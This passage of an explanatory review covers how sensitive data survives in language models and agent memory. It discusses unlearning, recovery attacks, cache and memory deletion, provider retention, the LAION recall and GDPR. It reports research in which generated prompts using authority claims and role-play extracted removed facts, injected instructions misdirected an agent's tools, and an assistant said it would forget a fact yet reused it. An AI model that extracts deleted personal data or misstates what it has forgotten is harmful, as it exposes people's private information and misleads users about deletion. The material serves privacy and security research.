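Someone could therefore undo unlearning by accident. If a developer removes one patient's diagnosis and a hospital then fine-tunes the model on thousands of similar records about other patients, the diagnosis might come back. Yoon and colleagues suggest rewording the forget set in many ways before unlearning. This made the names harder to restore and did less damage to the rest of the model.

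Real personal data seems to behave much like invented data. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrivUn*, tested 19 methods on contact details and other personal data from the Enron emails. Most methods changed mainly the model's last layers and left the middle ones nearly as they were, which made the data easy to restore by fine-tuning. A method the researchers designed to reach more layers still left about 30% of the data recoverable.

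Prompts alone can also recover some removed information. Gupta and colleagues removed two TOFU authors from a small Llama model with four different fine-tuning methods, then had a second model write and revise prompts to extract the 40 removed answers. The prompts used claims of authority, role-play or sentence completion. In one case, a prompt that mentioned academic research recovered an author's birthplace word for word, even though the model's behaviour had been almost indistinguishable from that of a model without the two authors, with a score of 0.999.

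On average the attacks succeeded 72.8% to 84.3% of the time, compared with 87.5% before any unlearning. These rates are probably somewhat too high, because another model graded the answers. When a person checked ten of its grades, three were wrong, including two where it had accepted a plausible but false answer. A model never trained on information about the authors would also produce some plausible answers, but luck can hardly explain the answers that were exactly right.

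Results on other languages conflict. Lizzo and Heck removed authors from Llama 3 in English with their own method. The model then passed the TOFU test in English, Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in Latin letters, but failed in Hindi written in its own script. Gupta and colleagues translated their 40 questions into seven languages and found leaks in only 2.95% of cases, with the most in German (10%) and none in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese. The two teams measured different things. Lizzo and Heck tested whether the model was statistically distinguishable from one that never had the information, and a model can fail that test without ever stating a fact outright. Gupta and colleagues counted overlapping words, which might miss a correct answer in another script. At the least, translation is a much weaker attack than a prompt designed to extract the information.

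Quantization was even less effective at recovering private facts. Developers often round a model's weights to fewer digits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. If unlearning has moved the weights only slightly, rounding can move them back, and Hu and colleagues cite earlier work in which this partly restored removed knowledge. In their own experiment, rounding barely lowered the error on insurance numbers after unlearning by gradient difference, from 0.93 to 0.91 on a scale where 0 means that every digit is right. Reading off the least likely digits lowered it to 0.16. When they used that method after the coarsest rounding, the error was 0.82, so the rounding had mostly erased the trace left by unlearning.

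Perfect retraining would stop all these attacks, which exploit flaws in approximate unlearning, but it would not stop someone who can compare the model before and after. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025) describes how to combine the two models' predictions so that the generated text favours words to which the old model gives a higher probability than the new one does. Suppose the old model gives HIV a probability of 2% after the patient's name and the new one gives it 0.1%, while both give diabetes 5%. Either model alone would suggest diabetes, but the probability of HIV has dropped by a factor of 20 while that of diabetes hasn't changed, which reveals that the diagnosis was HIV.

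Comparing the models from before and after unlearning is more useful to an attacker when the unlearning works better, because after exact unlearning the forget set is the only systematic difference between them. The attacker needs the old weights, which anyone may already have if the developer published them. *CRFU* (2025) describes a version of the attack that requires only query access and a record of the model's outputs from before the update.

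### A case where the information seemed to be gone

Unlearning does pass some tests. Deeb and Roger also fine-tuned a model on randomly generated names and birth years, then tried to remove them. In the first version of their paper, they could recover the birth years like everything else. After a conference reviewer asked about duplicate names, they discovered that some names appeared more than once with different birth years. When they corrected the data and repeated the experiment, the attack failed against two of the three methods, gradient difference and training on wrong answers, recovering less than 35% of the accuracy. The questions had four possible answers, and a model that had never seen the birth years got up to 31.2% of them right, so this attack had little or nothing left to find. For RMU, the method that scrambles activations, recovery remained high.

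Deeb and Roger suspect that facts from a late round of fine-tuning are easier to remove because they change the model only superficially. Facts from the original training appeared in many contexts and may be spread more widely through the model. Deeb and Roger therefore warn against testing unlearning only on invented facts added by fine-tuning, as this can make a method look more effective than it is.

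Some leaks, however, do come from a late round of fine-tuning. If a company fine-tunes a model on its own support tickets and then finds passwords in them, its situation is closer to the birthday experiment than to the one with historical events. It may not need unlearning, because it can go back to the model it started from and repeat only the fine-tuning, with the passwords removed from the tickets.

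Unlearning does not always remove fine-tuned facts. Hu and colleagues also fine-tuned their private facts into the model and used gradient difference to unlearn them, yet they recovered most of them. The models, settings and attacks all differed, so the results don't contradict each other. Retraining on similar facts and reading the ranking from the bottom also detect different traces, and a model can pass one test and fail the other. Deeb and Roger showed something similar when they deliberately stored birthdays in the first half of the layers and ran the unlearning only on the second half. Accuracy on the birthdays targeted for removal dropped to 35%, then quickly returned to 83% with retraining.

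### Starting again from fresh weights

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, offer an explanation for why the information so often survives. They trained one small model on English and Korean text and another on English only. Then they fine-tuned the first to copy the second's outputs until the two agreed almost perfectly, and the first no longer showed any knowledge of Korean in its answers. But when they trained both on Korean text, the first learned the language far faster than the second, because matching the outputs had not removed what was in its weights.

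A third model, which started from random weights and copied the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the one that had never seen it. This suggests a remedy in which the developer first applies ordinary unlearning and then trains a fresh model to imitate the result, a process called distillation. The fresh model learns only from the old model's outputs, so it doesn't pick up knowledge that remains in the old weights but no longer appears in those outputs.

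Distilling into completely random weights costs about as much as training a new model, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old weights only partly:

$$\theta_{\text{start}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+\alpha\beta N$$

$N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its scale, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 (keep the old weights) to 1 (replace them with noise). More damage made the removed ability harder to restore, but the model took longer to repair. At the strongest setting, the model resisted relearning as well as a retrained one, using 60% to 80% of the computation retraining needs. The developer also needed to label only 0.01% of the training data, whereas retraining requires finding every document that should be removed.

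On a larger model, Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion weights, the method made dangerous knowledge about biology and hacking harder to restore, but the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by 4.88%. Lee and colleagues think the score fell because they repaired the model with too little text. For the largest models, even 60% of a training run is very expensive, but developers who already distill large models into smaller ones could add an unlearning step at little extra cost.

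Nobody has shown that this works as well for a single diagnosis as for a whole language. The choice of model to copy probably matters. If gradient ascent has pushed a postcode to the bottom of the ranking, a fresh model that learns to match all of the old one's probabilities could also learn that suspiciously low ranking, provided that the person's name appears in the training text. For the version with partly damaged weights, Lee and colleagues started from a model they had trained to spread its probability evenly on the forget set, which is much closer to the right-hand column of the table. *DUET* also uses distillation, to build the effect of a hidden instruction into the weights. The prompt that had restored the Harry Potter answers then raised the score only from 6.0 to 7.3.

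Keeping information out of the training set takes less work than making a trained model forget it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered text about biological threats out of a training set and trained models with 6.9 billion weights on the rest. A simple word list cleared more than 91% of the documents, leaving the remainder for a small classifier to check. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The resulting models did as well on unrelated tasks as models trained on the unfiltered data, and they resisted attempts to teach them the missing material for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards, added after training, had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

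Filtering only works on information the developer can recognize before training, and topics are easier to recognize than secrets. Texts about dangerous viruses share a vocabulary, while a password inside a command can look like any other word, as the scans of Claude Code's settings files showed. A filter that misses a few of the virus texts still leaves the model with large gaps in its knowledge, but if it misses the one file with the hospital's key, it has not protected that key at all. A filter that removes most secrets still lowers the overall risk.

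O'Brien and colleagues also found that their models could use the missing knowledge once it was in the context. A model trained without a patient's record will still repeat the diagnosis if an agent finds the record in a file and loads it into the context.

### Why no test can prove that the information is gone

Deeb and Roger give a precise definition of removal. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question that nobody could guess, such as whether the patient's test was positive or negative, $\theta$ the weights after training, and $U$ the unlearning method. The information is gone only if

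$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In other words, if the test result had been different and the developer had trained and unlearned in the same way, the final weights should not differ in any predictable way.

No developer can check this directly, because it would have to train the model many times with each version of the answer. It can instead attack the model and see what comes out. A successful attack proves that the information is still there, but a failed one is inconclusive because a different attack or different settings might have found it. Deeb and Roger acknowledge this limit in their own method, which retrains the model on some of the hidden facts to undo what hides the others too. If an unlearning method hid each fact in a separate way, this retraining would not reveal the others.

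Looking inside a model helps test whether it has forgotten something, but the results are not conclusive. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) trained small decoders to turn each layer's activations into text. In one example, three models that had undergone different kinds of unlearning answered 2004, 2001 and 2000, but in all three the decoder recovered the correct answer, 2005, from a layer shortly before the end.

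The last step of a language model multiplies the final activations $R$ by a matrix $W$ to get a score for every token, then converts the scores to probabilities. If there is a direction $v$ for which every entry of $Wv$ is the same, moving $R$ along $v$ changes every score by the same amount and leaves the probabilities unchanged. The activations can then carry any amount of information along $v$ without affecting the model's answers.

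Reisizadeh and colleagues propose training the model against such decoders so that they can no longer recover the answer from any of the chosen layers. In their tests, this training made the removed text considerably harder to restore. But it only protects against decoders like the ones used in training, and somebody may build a better one.

Lizzo and Heck recommend three levels of testing: the original questions, then the same questions in other wordings, languages and scripts, and finally deliberate attacks. They add that passing all three would still not certify deletion. Xu and colleagues want developers to state in advance which routes to the information they will test, under which attacks and for how long afterwards. They would count a removal as successful only if every test result falls below a fixed threshold. They want the tests repeated because a later update can bring the information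 back. They also point out that testing the model does not show whether copies remain in an agent's memory or a search index.

Researchers can compare an unlearned model with a retrained one, as Hu and colleagues did, because their models are small and they know which data the model should forget. A developer that skipped retraining because of the cost has no retrained model for comparison, and if it had one, it would use that instead of the unlearned model.

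Retraining is easier to verify because an auditor can examine how the developer trained the model instead of testing its outputs. If the developer keeps a record of every file it trained on, the auditor can check that the hospital's log is not among them. The auditor still has to trust that the record is complete and has to search the other files for the same diagnosis.

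## Can information be removed from a conversation or an agent's memory?

If someone pastes a password into a coding agent's session, closing the session clears the password from the model's context. But the agent may have worked for hours before anyone notices the paste, and closing the session also discards that work. Context purging is the attempt to remove one item from a conversation, its KV cache or an agent's memory after the model has processed it, while keeping the rest.

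### Why later cache entries depend on the deleted text

Suppose the hospital programmer's session is 32,000 tokens long, and the line with the diagnosis takes up 100 of them near the beginning. *KVEraser* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides such a text into a prefix, the span to erase, and the suffix that follows it. The KV cache holds keys and values for every token, and a program can easily delete the span's entries because it knows their positions.

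The entries for the suffix cause the trouble. In each layer, the model compares a token with all the earlier ones and mixes in information from those that seem relevant:

$$a_i=\sum_{j\le i} w_{ij}\,v_j$$

Here $v_j$ is the value of token $j$, and the shares $w_{ij}$ add up to 1. The next layer computes its own keys and values from the result. In the first layer, a token's key and value depend only on the token and its position, but in later layers they also depend on the text before it. If a later line says that the patient's next appointment is on Friday, the cached entries for "patient" may contain information about the diagnosis, and deleting the span that states the diagnosis doesn't change those entries.

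Deleting a passage doesn't affect the prefix entries, because they don't depend on later text. For an exact result, the provider can keep them and run the model again on the whole suffix. The amount of computation depends on the length of the suffix, however short the deleted passage was. Processing $L$ tokens after a prefix of $P$ tokens takes about $LP+L^2/2$ comparisons for each attention head (one of several units in a layer that make these comparisons). Removing the 100-token diagnosis, with 1,000 tokens before it and 30,900 after it, takes about 508 million comparisons per head.

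### A cheaper edit that leaves traces

KVEraser avoids this work by leaving the suffix entries as they are. Li and colleagues trained a small add-on that reads the prefix and the span, then writes new entries for the span's positions. They trained it until the model continued the text as if the span had never been there, so the new entries have to counteract any information about the span that remains in the suffix entries. In the hospital example, this takes about 105,000 comparisons per head.

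In their main test, the researchers hid two "magic numbers" for the same key in a long text, erased the earlier one and asked the model for the key's number. Both full recomputation and KVEraser gave nearly perfect results on Qwen3-8B for texts of 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. Over that range, recomputation time grew 17.6-fold, while KVEraser's time grew by 29.6%.

Simpler methods did badly. On Llama 3.1 8B, cutting out the span's entries and moving up the suffix produced the right answer at most 3% of the time. Telling the model to ignore the passage worked in 5% of cases at 1,000 tokens and 51% at 32,000. On Qwen, the same instruction became less effective as the text grew, and the model increasingly gave both numbers. Recomputing only 15% of the suffix produced the right answer on Llama at most 34% of the time.

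KVEraser was less reliable on more realistic tasks. Li and colleagues inserted misleading passages into long documents, erased them from the cache and asked 822 questions. The model got 94 wrong, and in about half of those it relied on the erased passage. The researchers also erased malicious instructions that told an agent to use the wrong tool. The agent chose the wrong tool in 14 of 100 cases, each time the one named in the erased instructions. Full recomputation led to fewer mistakes but took 2.9 to 10.7 times as long.

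Li and colleagues acknowledge that the reused suffix entries still reflect the erased span. Like approximate unlearning, KVEraser therefore trains for the right behaviour without removing the information. They also tested it only with ordinary questions and did not try to extract the erased text. KVEraser may be good enough for an outdated passage, where only the model's later answers matter. For a diagnosis, recomputation is safer, and it never takes more computation than processing the text did the first time.

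### "I live in Paris"

Even an exact recomputation helps only if the remaining text does not repeat or reflect the deleted passage. In a conversation, much of the text after that passage consists of the model's own replies, which it wrote while the passage was still in its context.

Deleting messages from a conversation can leave the information in them recoverable from the replies that remain. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) demonstrated this with Google's Gemini. A user wrote "I live in Paris", then asked whether there was a river nearby, whether they could swim there and which museums to visit. The user deleted the two exchanges that named Paris, but the remaining replies still mentioned the Seine and the Louvre. When the user later asked for a job application that stated a preferred city, Gemini wrote Paris.

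ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot had similar problems. A user asked ChatGPT to forget a fact, but the fact came up again in the next exchange. In Copilot, the user removed a fact from "Saved memories", and Copilot said it would not retain the fact. Copilot still referred to it again because it remained in the chat history.

Ohrimenko proposes a stricter rule. Let $\text{context}(m')$ be the set of messages that the model had in view when it wrote the reply $m'$. Deleting a message $m$ then means deleting the whole set

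$$\text{Dep}(m)=\{m\}\cup\bigcup_{m':\,m\in\text{context}(m')}\text{Dep}(m')$$

This set contains the message, every reply the model wrote with it in view, every reply it wrote with one of those replies in view, and so on. In one of her examples, the user writes the odd-numbered messages and the model replies with the even-numbered ones:

| Reply | Messages in view |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 ("I live in Paris") |
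| 4 | 1, 3 |
| 6 | 5 |
| 8 | 1, 7 |

Deleting message 1 also means deleting replies 2, 4 and 8, while reply 6 can stay. Reply 8 would have to be deleted even if the model had seen reply 4 instead of message 1 when writing it, because reply 4 might mention Paris. For the same reason, even a model whose context window holds only the last five messages can pass a fact from one reply to the next long after the original message has left the window.

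The rule would delete far too much if applied to an ordinary chatbot. A chatbot's input usually includes the previous exchange, so each reply depends on everything before it, and removing one message would remove everything after it. Ohrimenko's system, DeLLM, keeps the messages in a database and gives the model at most five past messages, those closest in meaning to the new one. It records which messages went into each reply in a provenance graph. To delete a message, it follows the links from that message to the replies that depend on it.

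### What happened to the "deleted" facts

Ohrimenko gave models facts about 100 invented people and about authors from the TOFU test, asked them to delete some of the facts, and then asked questions about those facts. When OpenAI's gpt-5-nano could see the full conversation, it correctly answered 89% of the questions about the authors chosen for deletion before the deletion requests and 95% afterwards. Ohrimenko suggests that the requests helped because they repeated the facts and put them closer to the questions.

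DeLLM, which also removed the derived replies, reduced accuracy on the deleted personal facts from 100% to 2.5%. A model that had never received the facts scored 1.7%. On TOFU's questions about fictional authors, accuracy fell only to 37.5%, but a model without any memory scored 35%, so most of the remaining correct answers were probably guesses. DeLLM did not reduce accuracy on the facts it was supposed to keep.

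A system without a provenance graph can search for messages that are similar in meaning to the deleted fact and remove those. Ohrimenko tried this on 20 of the invented people. At one setting, the model still answered 9% of the questions about deleted facts, and its accuracy on the other facts dropped from 100% to 86%. To match DeLLM's result, the search had to remove so many messages that accuracy on the other facts fell to 25.8%. Similarity is a poor guide to which messages came from the deleted one. If a user deletes "I live in Paris", the search may rate "I work in Paris" as more similar than the reply "The Seine is nearby", even though only the reply came from the deleted message.

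DeLLM can reduce accuracy even when nobody deletes anything, because it gives the model less of the conversation. On a set of long chats between people, accuracy was 5 to 7 percentage points lower than when the model had the whole chat, although DeLLM did better on the TOFU facts.

The graph also covers only what the model wrote. If the user later types "I usually run next to the Seine", the graph doesn't link that message to "I live in Paris", so deleting "I live in Paris" leaves the later message in place.

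Ohrimenko's definition also allows a system to keep a deleted message on disk as long as the model can no longer access it. The delete tool in *Verifiable Memory* (2026), for example, marks an entry as deleted but keeps its content for later inspection. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system, Kumiho, that keeps every old version for auditing. Hiding the information stops the agent from using it but doesn't protect it from someone who copies the database.

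### Forgetting in the middle of a task

Besides messages, an agent's session contains the agent's summaries of earlier work, its plans for next steps and the arguments it prepares for its tools, such as a delivery address. In *Forgetting Without Restarting*, Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to a sensitive item in such a session. They built 280 scripted sessions from three existing test suites and ran them mainly on Llama 3.1 8B.

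Each session began without the sensitive item, such as the user's home address. The item then came in from the agent's stored memory or a tool's output, and the model included it in at least one answer, summary or plan. The researchers applied a forgetting method, then gave the agent another task in the same session, such as booking an appointment near the user's home. They counted a leak if the item appeared in the answer, a tool argument or a new memory entry.

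| Forgetting method | Facts from memory (LongMemEval) | Identifiers from tools (ToolSandbox) | Office, travel and banking tasks (AgentDojo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 100% | 97% |
| Delete the stored record | 86% | 100% | 97% |
| Tell the agent to forget | 38% | 72% | 0% |
| Delete the source text only | 84% | 94% | 39% |
| Delete the source and everything derived from it | 0% | 0% | 0% |
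| Replay the session without the item | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Deleting the stored record made no difference because the agent had already copied the item into the running session.

The 0% leak rate for telling the agent to forget is misleading because the AgentDojo tasks never called for the item. When the researchers asked for it in six ways, at least one got the agent to reveal it in every session they tested. Just asking the agent what it had been told to forget worked in 87% to 100% of cases. When they cut the item's span out of the KV cache instead, the item still leaked in up to 93% of sessions.

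A deleted item can also influence an agent that never mentions it. In another experiment, a user objected to one of two nearly equivalent providers, then withdrew the objection. Agents that had never seen the objection avoided that provider 32% of the time. After the researchers deleted the stored record, the agent avoided the provider every time, and after they deleted the source text, it still did so 80% of the time. The agent never gave the objection as a reason, so searching its output for the deleted text would have found nothing.

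### Replaying the session

Yao and colleagues remove this influence by going back to the point before the item arrived. They treat a session as a series of steps,

$$R_t=F(R_{t-1},o_t)$$

where $R_t$ is everything the session contains after step $t$, and $o_t$ is what came in from outside at that step. If the item first arrives at step $\tau$, everything up to $\tau-1$ is the same as it would have been without it. The system restores that state, takes the item out of $o_\tau$ and runs the remaining steps again. In a session of $T$ steps this means repeating $T-\tau+1$ of them, so an item that arrives at step 15 of 20 costs six steps. A provenance graph shows where the item entered.

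Replay stopped the leaks in all three suites and brought avoidance of the provider back to 32%. In all 450 comparisons where the researchers fixed the model's random choices, the replayed agent produced exactly the same tokens as an agent that had never seen the item.

Replay reprocessed 133 tokens on average, compared with 1,235 for a complete restart. But most of this saving doesn't require a provenance graph, because a restart that reused the cache for the unchanged prefix, as many providers already do, reprocessed only 202. The rest of the saving came from later turns that didn't depend on the item, which replay could copy instead of generating again. The researchers knew which turns these were because they had written the scripts, but a real agent would have to identify them itself. If every later turn depends on the item, replay reprocesses as many tokens as a restart with a cache.

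The guarantee also requires that the model's random choices be fixed, that all later input be the same as it would have been without the item, and that the agent has done nothing in the outside world that can't be undone. A person's replies can easily break the second condition. If the agent asks whether to book an appointment at an HIV clinic and the user types "yes", a replay without the diagnosis would contain an answer to a question the agent never asked. An email or web search that the agent has already sent breaks the third.

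### Memory that outlasts the session

Long-term memory makes derived copies harder to trace, because an agent writes summaries, reads them weeks later and uses them to write new ones. In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a made-up code, let the system add it to a summary, deleted the original message and then asked for the code. Qwen2.5-7B gave the correct code in about two thirds of cases, but never did so when it had not been shown the code earlier.

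The summaries in that experiment copied the messages word for word, so the code was bound to survive. In a more informative follow-up experiment, the researchers stored only the parts of a code, in separate records, along with a rule for combining them. Three models put the whole code back together in 62% to 99% of cases, although a search of the memory for the complete code would have found nothing.

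Summaries written by a model are less predictable. In an experiment in *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026), a small model copied 14 of 35 planted secrets exactly into its own notes. The researchers also read the code of mem0, an open-source memory system for agents, and found that deleting a memory writes its old text into a history table. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested mem0 and five other memory systems. After a deletion, 69.8% to 89.6% of the affected items were still available to the agent.

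An agent's memory might also offset unlearning in the model's weights. In *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) removed facts about TOFU authors from Qwen3-8B and scored how many words its answers shared with the correct ones. With one unlearning method, the score was 16.8%, but it rose to 30.1% when the model could use a memory store. This is weak evidence because the store improved answers about all the authors, not just the removed ones, and according to a diagram of the experiment, the store never contained the removed facts.

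Ameur and colleagues offer a solution based on cryptographic erasure. Their system, Linera, encrypts every item in the memory and computes the key for a derived item from the keys of everything the model had in view when it wrote it:

$$k_d=H(k_1,\dots,k_m,r_d)$$

$H$ is a function that nobody can run backwards, $k_1$ to $k_m$ are the keys of the source items, and $r_d$ is a secret value that belongs only to the new item. Suppose Alice tells an agent her door code, the agent includes it in a summary, and it later writes a profile from that summary. To delete her message, Linera changes its master secret so that it can no longer produce the message's key. Without that key, nobody can compute the summary's key, and without the summary's key, nobody can compute the profile's key. Linera does not have to find the copies, so this also works for copies in old backups.

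The researchers then simulated an attacker who had every file and all the current keys. They recovered 70 of 71 deleted secrets after ordinary deletion and 67 when every item had its own independent key. With Linera they recovered none. The method does not help if Alice also mentioned the code in another message, or if somebody copied the readable text before she deleted it.

### What complete removal costs

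Discarding the session is the simplest option and requires no record of what the agent derived from the sensitive information. The user loses the work or has to repeat it, and must also delete any memory notes the agent wrote during the session. Little is lost with a short chat, but discarding an agent's months of accumulated memory means losing everything that made the memory useful.

If a system records which messages each memory came from, a user can delete messages and still keep part of the memory, but often much less than expected. Linera makes a summary unreadable if the user deletes any message it was based on, even one whose content doesn't appear in the summary. If users delete a random share $p$ of all messages, a summary based on $f$ messages survives with a probability of about $(1-p)^f$. If $p$ is 1%, a note based on four messages has a 96% chance of surviving, and a summary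 based on 130 has a 27% chance. In Ameur and colleagues' tests, deleting 1% of messages removed 73.0% of derived memories when the agent summarized whole sessions, but only 3.8% when it took notes on four messages at a time. The agent also answered questions better with the four-message notes.

The agent can write new summaries from the remaining messages, which takes one model call for each affected session. Other kinds of memory are harder to rebuild. When Zhao and colleagues tried to repair everything they could after a deletion, they restored only 24.6% of the candidates in one test and 5.5% in another, partly because many stored results could not be computed without the deleted input.

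The record also has to be almost perfect. When Zhao and colleagues randomly removed 1% of the links from their provenance graph, 17.7% of the items that should have been deleted stayed available. When they removed 5%, 61.8% did. A single missing link can cause the deletion to miss a summary and everything the agent later wrote from it.

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found that only 66 dealt with forgetting and only 27 with undoing the effects of a bad record. It also points out that erasing information conflicts with keeping an audit trail, because a permanent log that lets an auditor trace a diagnosis through the system makes the diagnosis harder to erase. Linera's own record contains only random labels and links, but these still show that a deleted item existed and how many others depended on it.

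Replay and key destruction work only inside the system that keeps the record, so they do not affect a provider's separate request logs or a copy that a court has ordered the provider to preserve.

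## Which copies can nobody recall, and what does the law require?

After the hospital programmer purges the coding agent's session, the provider still has its own copy of the log. The programmer can ask the provider to delete it, and the provider usually will, but every provider's terms contain exceptions.

OpenAI promises in *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) to remove a deleted ChatGPT conversation from its systems within 30 days. It removes API traffic, which is what other companies' software sends to its models and gets back, from its logs after 30 days. It never logs the traffic of business customers with a "zero data retention" agreement. Anthropic and Google published comparable terms in 2025:

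| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chat that the user deletes | Removed within 30 days | Removed within 30 days | Removed from the account, then from storage |
| Business API traffic | 30 days | 30 days | 55 days, to detect abuse |
| What the company keeps longer | Anything it needs for legal or security reasons | Chats flagged as violations for two years, their safety scores for seven | Chats that human reviewers have read, for up to three years |
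| Training | Consumers can opt out; business data excluded by default | Consumers can opt out; business data excluded by default | Consumers can opt out; paid API traffic excluded |

A pasted log full of passwords could plausibly trigger a safety filter, since it looks like something a hacker might have stolen. In that case the longer period would apply.

Deleting a chat also does not change a model that has already trained on it. Anthropic's terms exclude deleted chats from future training, but not from a run that has already started, so deleting a chat a month later might be too late.

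### The order to keep deleted chats

The legal exception mattered a great deal in 2025, when The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI over its use of their articles and wanted ChatGPT's output as evidence. On May 13, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise delete. According to Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, in *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, the order covered chats that users had asked OpenAI to delete and data that privacy laws entitled them to have erased. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) explains that the judge wanted to find out whether the deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence of copyright infringement.

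Malwarebytes' *OpenAI forced to preserve ChatGPT chats* quotes a letter in which OpenAI objected that the order forced it to "jettison its commitment" to let users control their data. OpenAI also argued that the publishers had no evidence that deleted chats contained more of their content than other chats. Within days the judge refused to reconsider, saying it was too early to weigh the burden against the benefit.

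The order covered the free version of ChatGPT, the Plus, Pro and Team subscriptions, and ordinary API traffic. It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu versions, or customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had no logs of their traffic to preserve.

OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on September 26, 2025, under an agreement that the court approved on October 9. The company must still keep most of the data it had already set aside and continue preserving output from accounts named in the agreement. Conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK are exempt. If an American told ChatGPT about an HIV diagnosis in June 2025 and deleted the chat the same day, OpenAI may therefore still have a copy.

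OpenAI says only a small, audited team can open the archive, and in October 2025 it said it was not handing the data to the newspapers or the court "at this time". The order probably did most users no direct harm, but it preserved copies that an intruder could steal or a later court could demand, and users could do nothing about it. OpenAI had not broken its promise, because the promise had always excluded data that the law required it to keep.

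Similar orders may become easier to carry out. OpenAI complained that retaining the data would take months of engineering. Maatman and colleagues, who advise companies on such cases, recommend building in advance systems that can pause deletion for a chosen user, region or product.

### Published weights and their descendants

A court or a customer can at least find OpenAI and tell it what to do. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the file, copy it and run it offline. The developer can withdraw the download page or change the licence, but it cannot delete or change the copies people already have. In early 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved. Within about a week, somebody posted them on a file-sharing network, and Meta never recovered the copies.

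People also build new models out of published ones. If $\theta$ are the published weights and $\Delta$ is the change made by fine-tuning, the new model has the weights

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta+\Delta$$

Fine-tuning usually makes $\Delta$ small, so most of what $\theta$ had memorized is likely to survive in the new model. Some hobbyists average the weights of several models, which also mixes their memorized text. Suppose the developer later discovers the patient's diagnosis in its training data and releases a corrected version, $\theta^*$. The owner of each descendant would have to hear about the correction, then either repeat the fine-tuning on $\theta^*$ or add the old $\Delta$ to it and hope the result still works. Sites that host models let people record which model they started from, but don't require it.

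Other developers train models on a published model's answers instead of building on its weights. These models learn only what the answers contain, as the distillation experiments with Korean showed, so a diagnosis that the first model almost never outputs would probably not reach them. If the diagnosis did appear in an answer, it would be ordinary text in a new dataset, and the first model's developer would not know who had that dataset.

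### How LAION withdrew a dataset

The image dataset LAION-5B is an example of a recall in which the publisher cooperated. LAION, a German non-profit organisation, released it in March 2022 as a list of about 5.85 billion web addresses of images, with captions. Developers download the images from those addresses to train models. In September 2022, an American artist found that the dataset linked to two photographs of her face, which her doctor had taken in 2013 and which she had approved only for her medical file. LAION said that it did not host any pictures, so people should ask the website that did. Removing a picture from that website prevents future downloads from it but does not delete the copies that developers have already made.

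In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that 3,226 entries in the LAION-5B dataset were suspected links to images of child sexual abuse. Outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. LAION took the dataset offline at once and spent eight months checking it against lists kept by child-protection groups. It then published a new version, Re-LAION-5B, with 2,236 links removed, about one in every 2.6 million.

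LAION could not delete the old version from other people's disks. It asked people who had copies to switch to the new version, or to compare the two lists and remove anything missing from the new one. The same comparison also helps a malicious user narrow down which links LAION removed, much as an old clone of a code repository reveals what someone later tried to hide.

The reissue did not change any model that had trained on the first version. The best known of these models, Stable Diffusion 1.5, had been free to download since October 2022. Thiel's report recommended that sites stop distributing models based on it unless those models had added safeguards. Runway, which had released it, removed it from the model-hosting site Hugging Face in August 2024. Copies that other users had already uploaded stayed available, as did the many image generators built from it.

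LAION's case was unusually well suited to a recall. Possessing the images is a crime almost everywhere, expert organisations already had lists for identifying them, and the publisher acted within a day. No comparable list exists for medical photographs.

### What European law means by erasure

If the hospital is in the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies from the moment the programmer pastes the log. The hospital must notify the data-protection authority within 72 hours of discovering the mistake, unless harm is unlikely. It must also tell the patient if the risk to them is high.

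Article 17 of the GDPR gives people the right to have their personal data erased, for example when an organisation no longer needs it or processed it unlawfully, or when they withdraw consent. The organisation normally has one month to respond. The right has exceptions, including for legal duties and legal claims, so the hospital can keep the diagnosis in the patient's medical record. But it has no such reason to keep a stray copy in a coding agent's logs, and it would have to tell the provider to delete that copy.

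The law requires less once data has spread. An organisation that has made the data public must take "reasonable steps" to tell others who are using it that the person wants it erased. Under Article 19, it must also pass the request on to everyone it gave the data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. A developer that has published its weights could therefore comply by posting a notice and a corrected model, even if thousands of old copies remained in use.

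Article 17 does not define erasure, and it applies to a model's weights only if they contain personal data. In July 2024 Hamburg's data-protection authority argued that they do not, because a language model stores relations between fragments of words and no record of any person. On this view, a patient can make demands about the training data and the model's answers, but not about the weights.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, took a stricter position in its Opinion 28/2024 that December. It said that authorities cannot assume a model trained on personal data is anonymous and must examine each case. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set from it, and very unlikely that its answers would reveal such data, whether or not the user was trying to obtain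 it. Authorities must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

That test makes extraction attacks legally relevant. A model that refuses to answer questions about the patient could still fail it if someone with the weights could recover the diagnosis. The developer would have to document why such an attack is unlikely to succeed. If the diagnosis appeared only once in training, however, the model might well pass.

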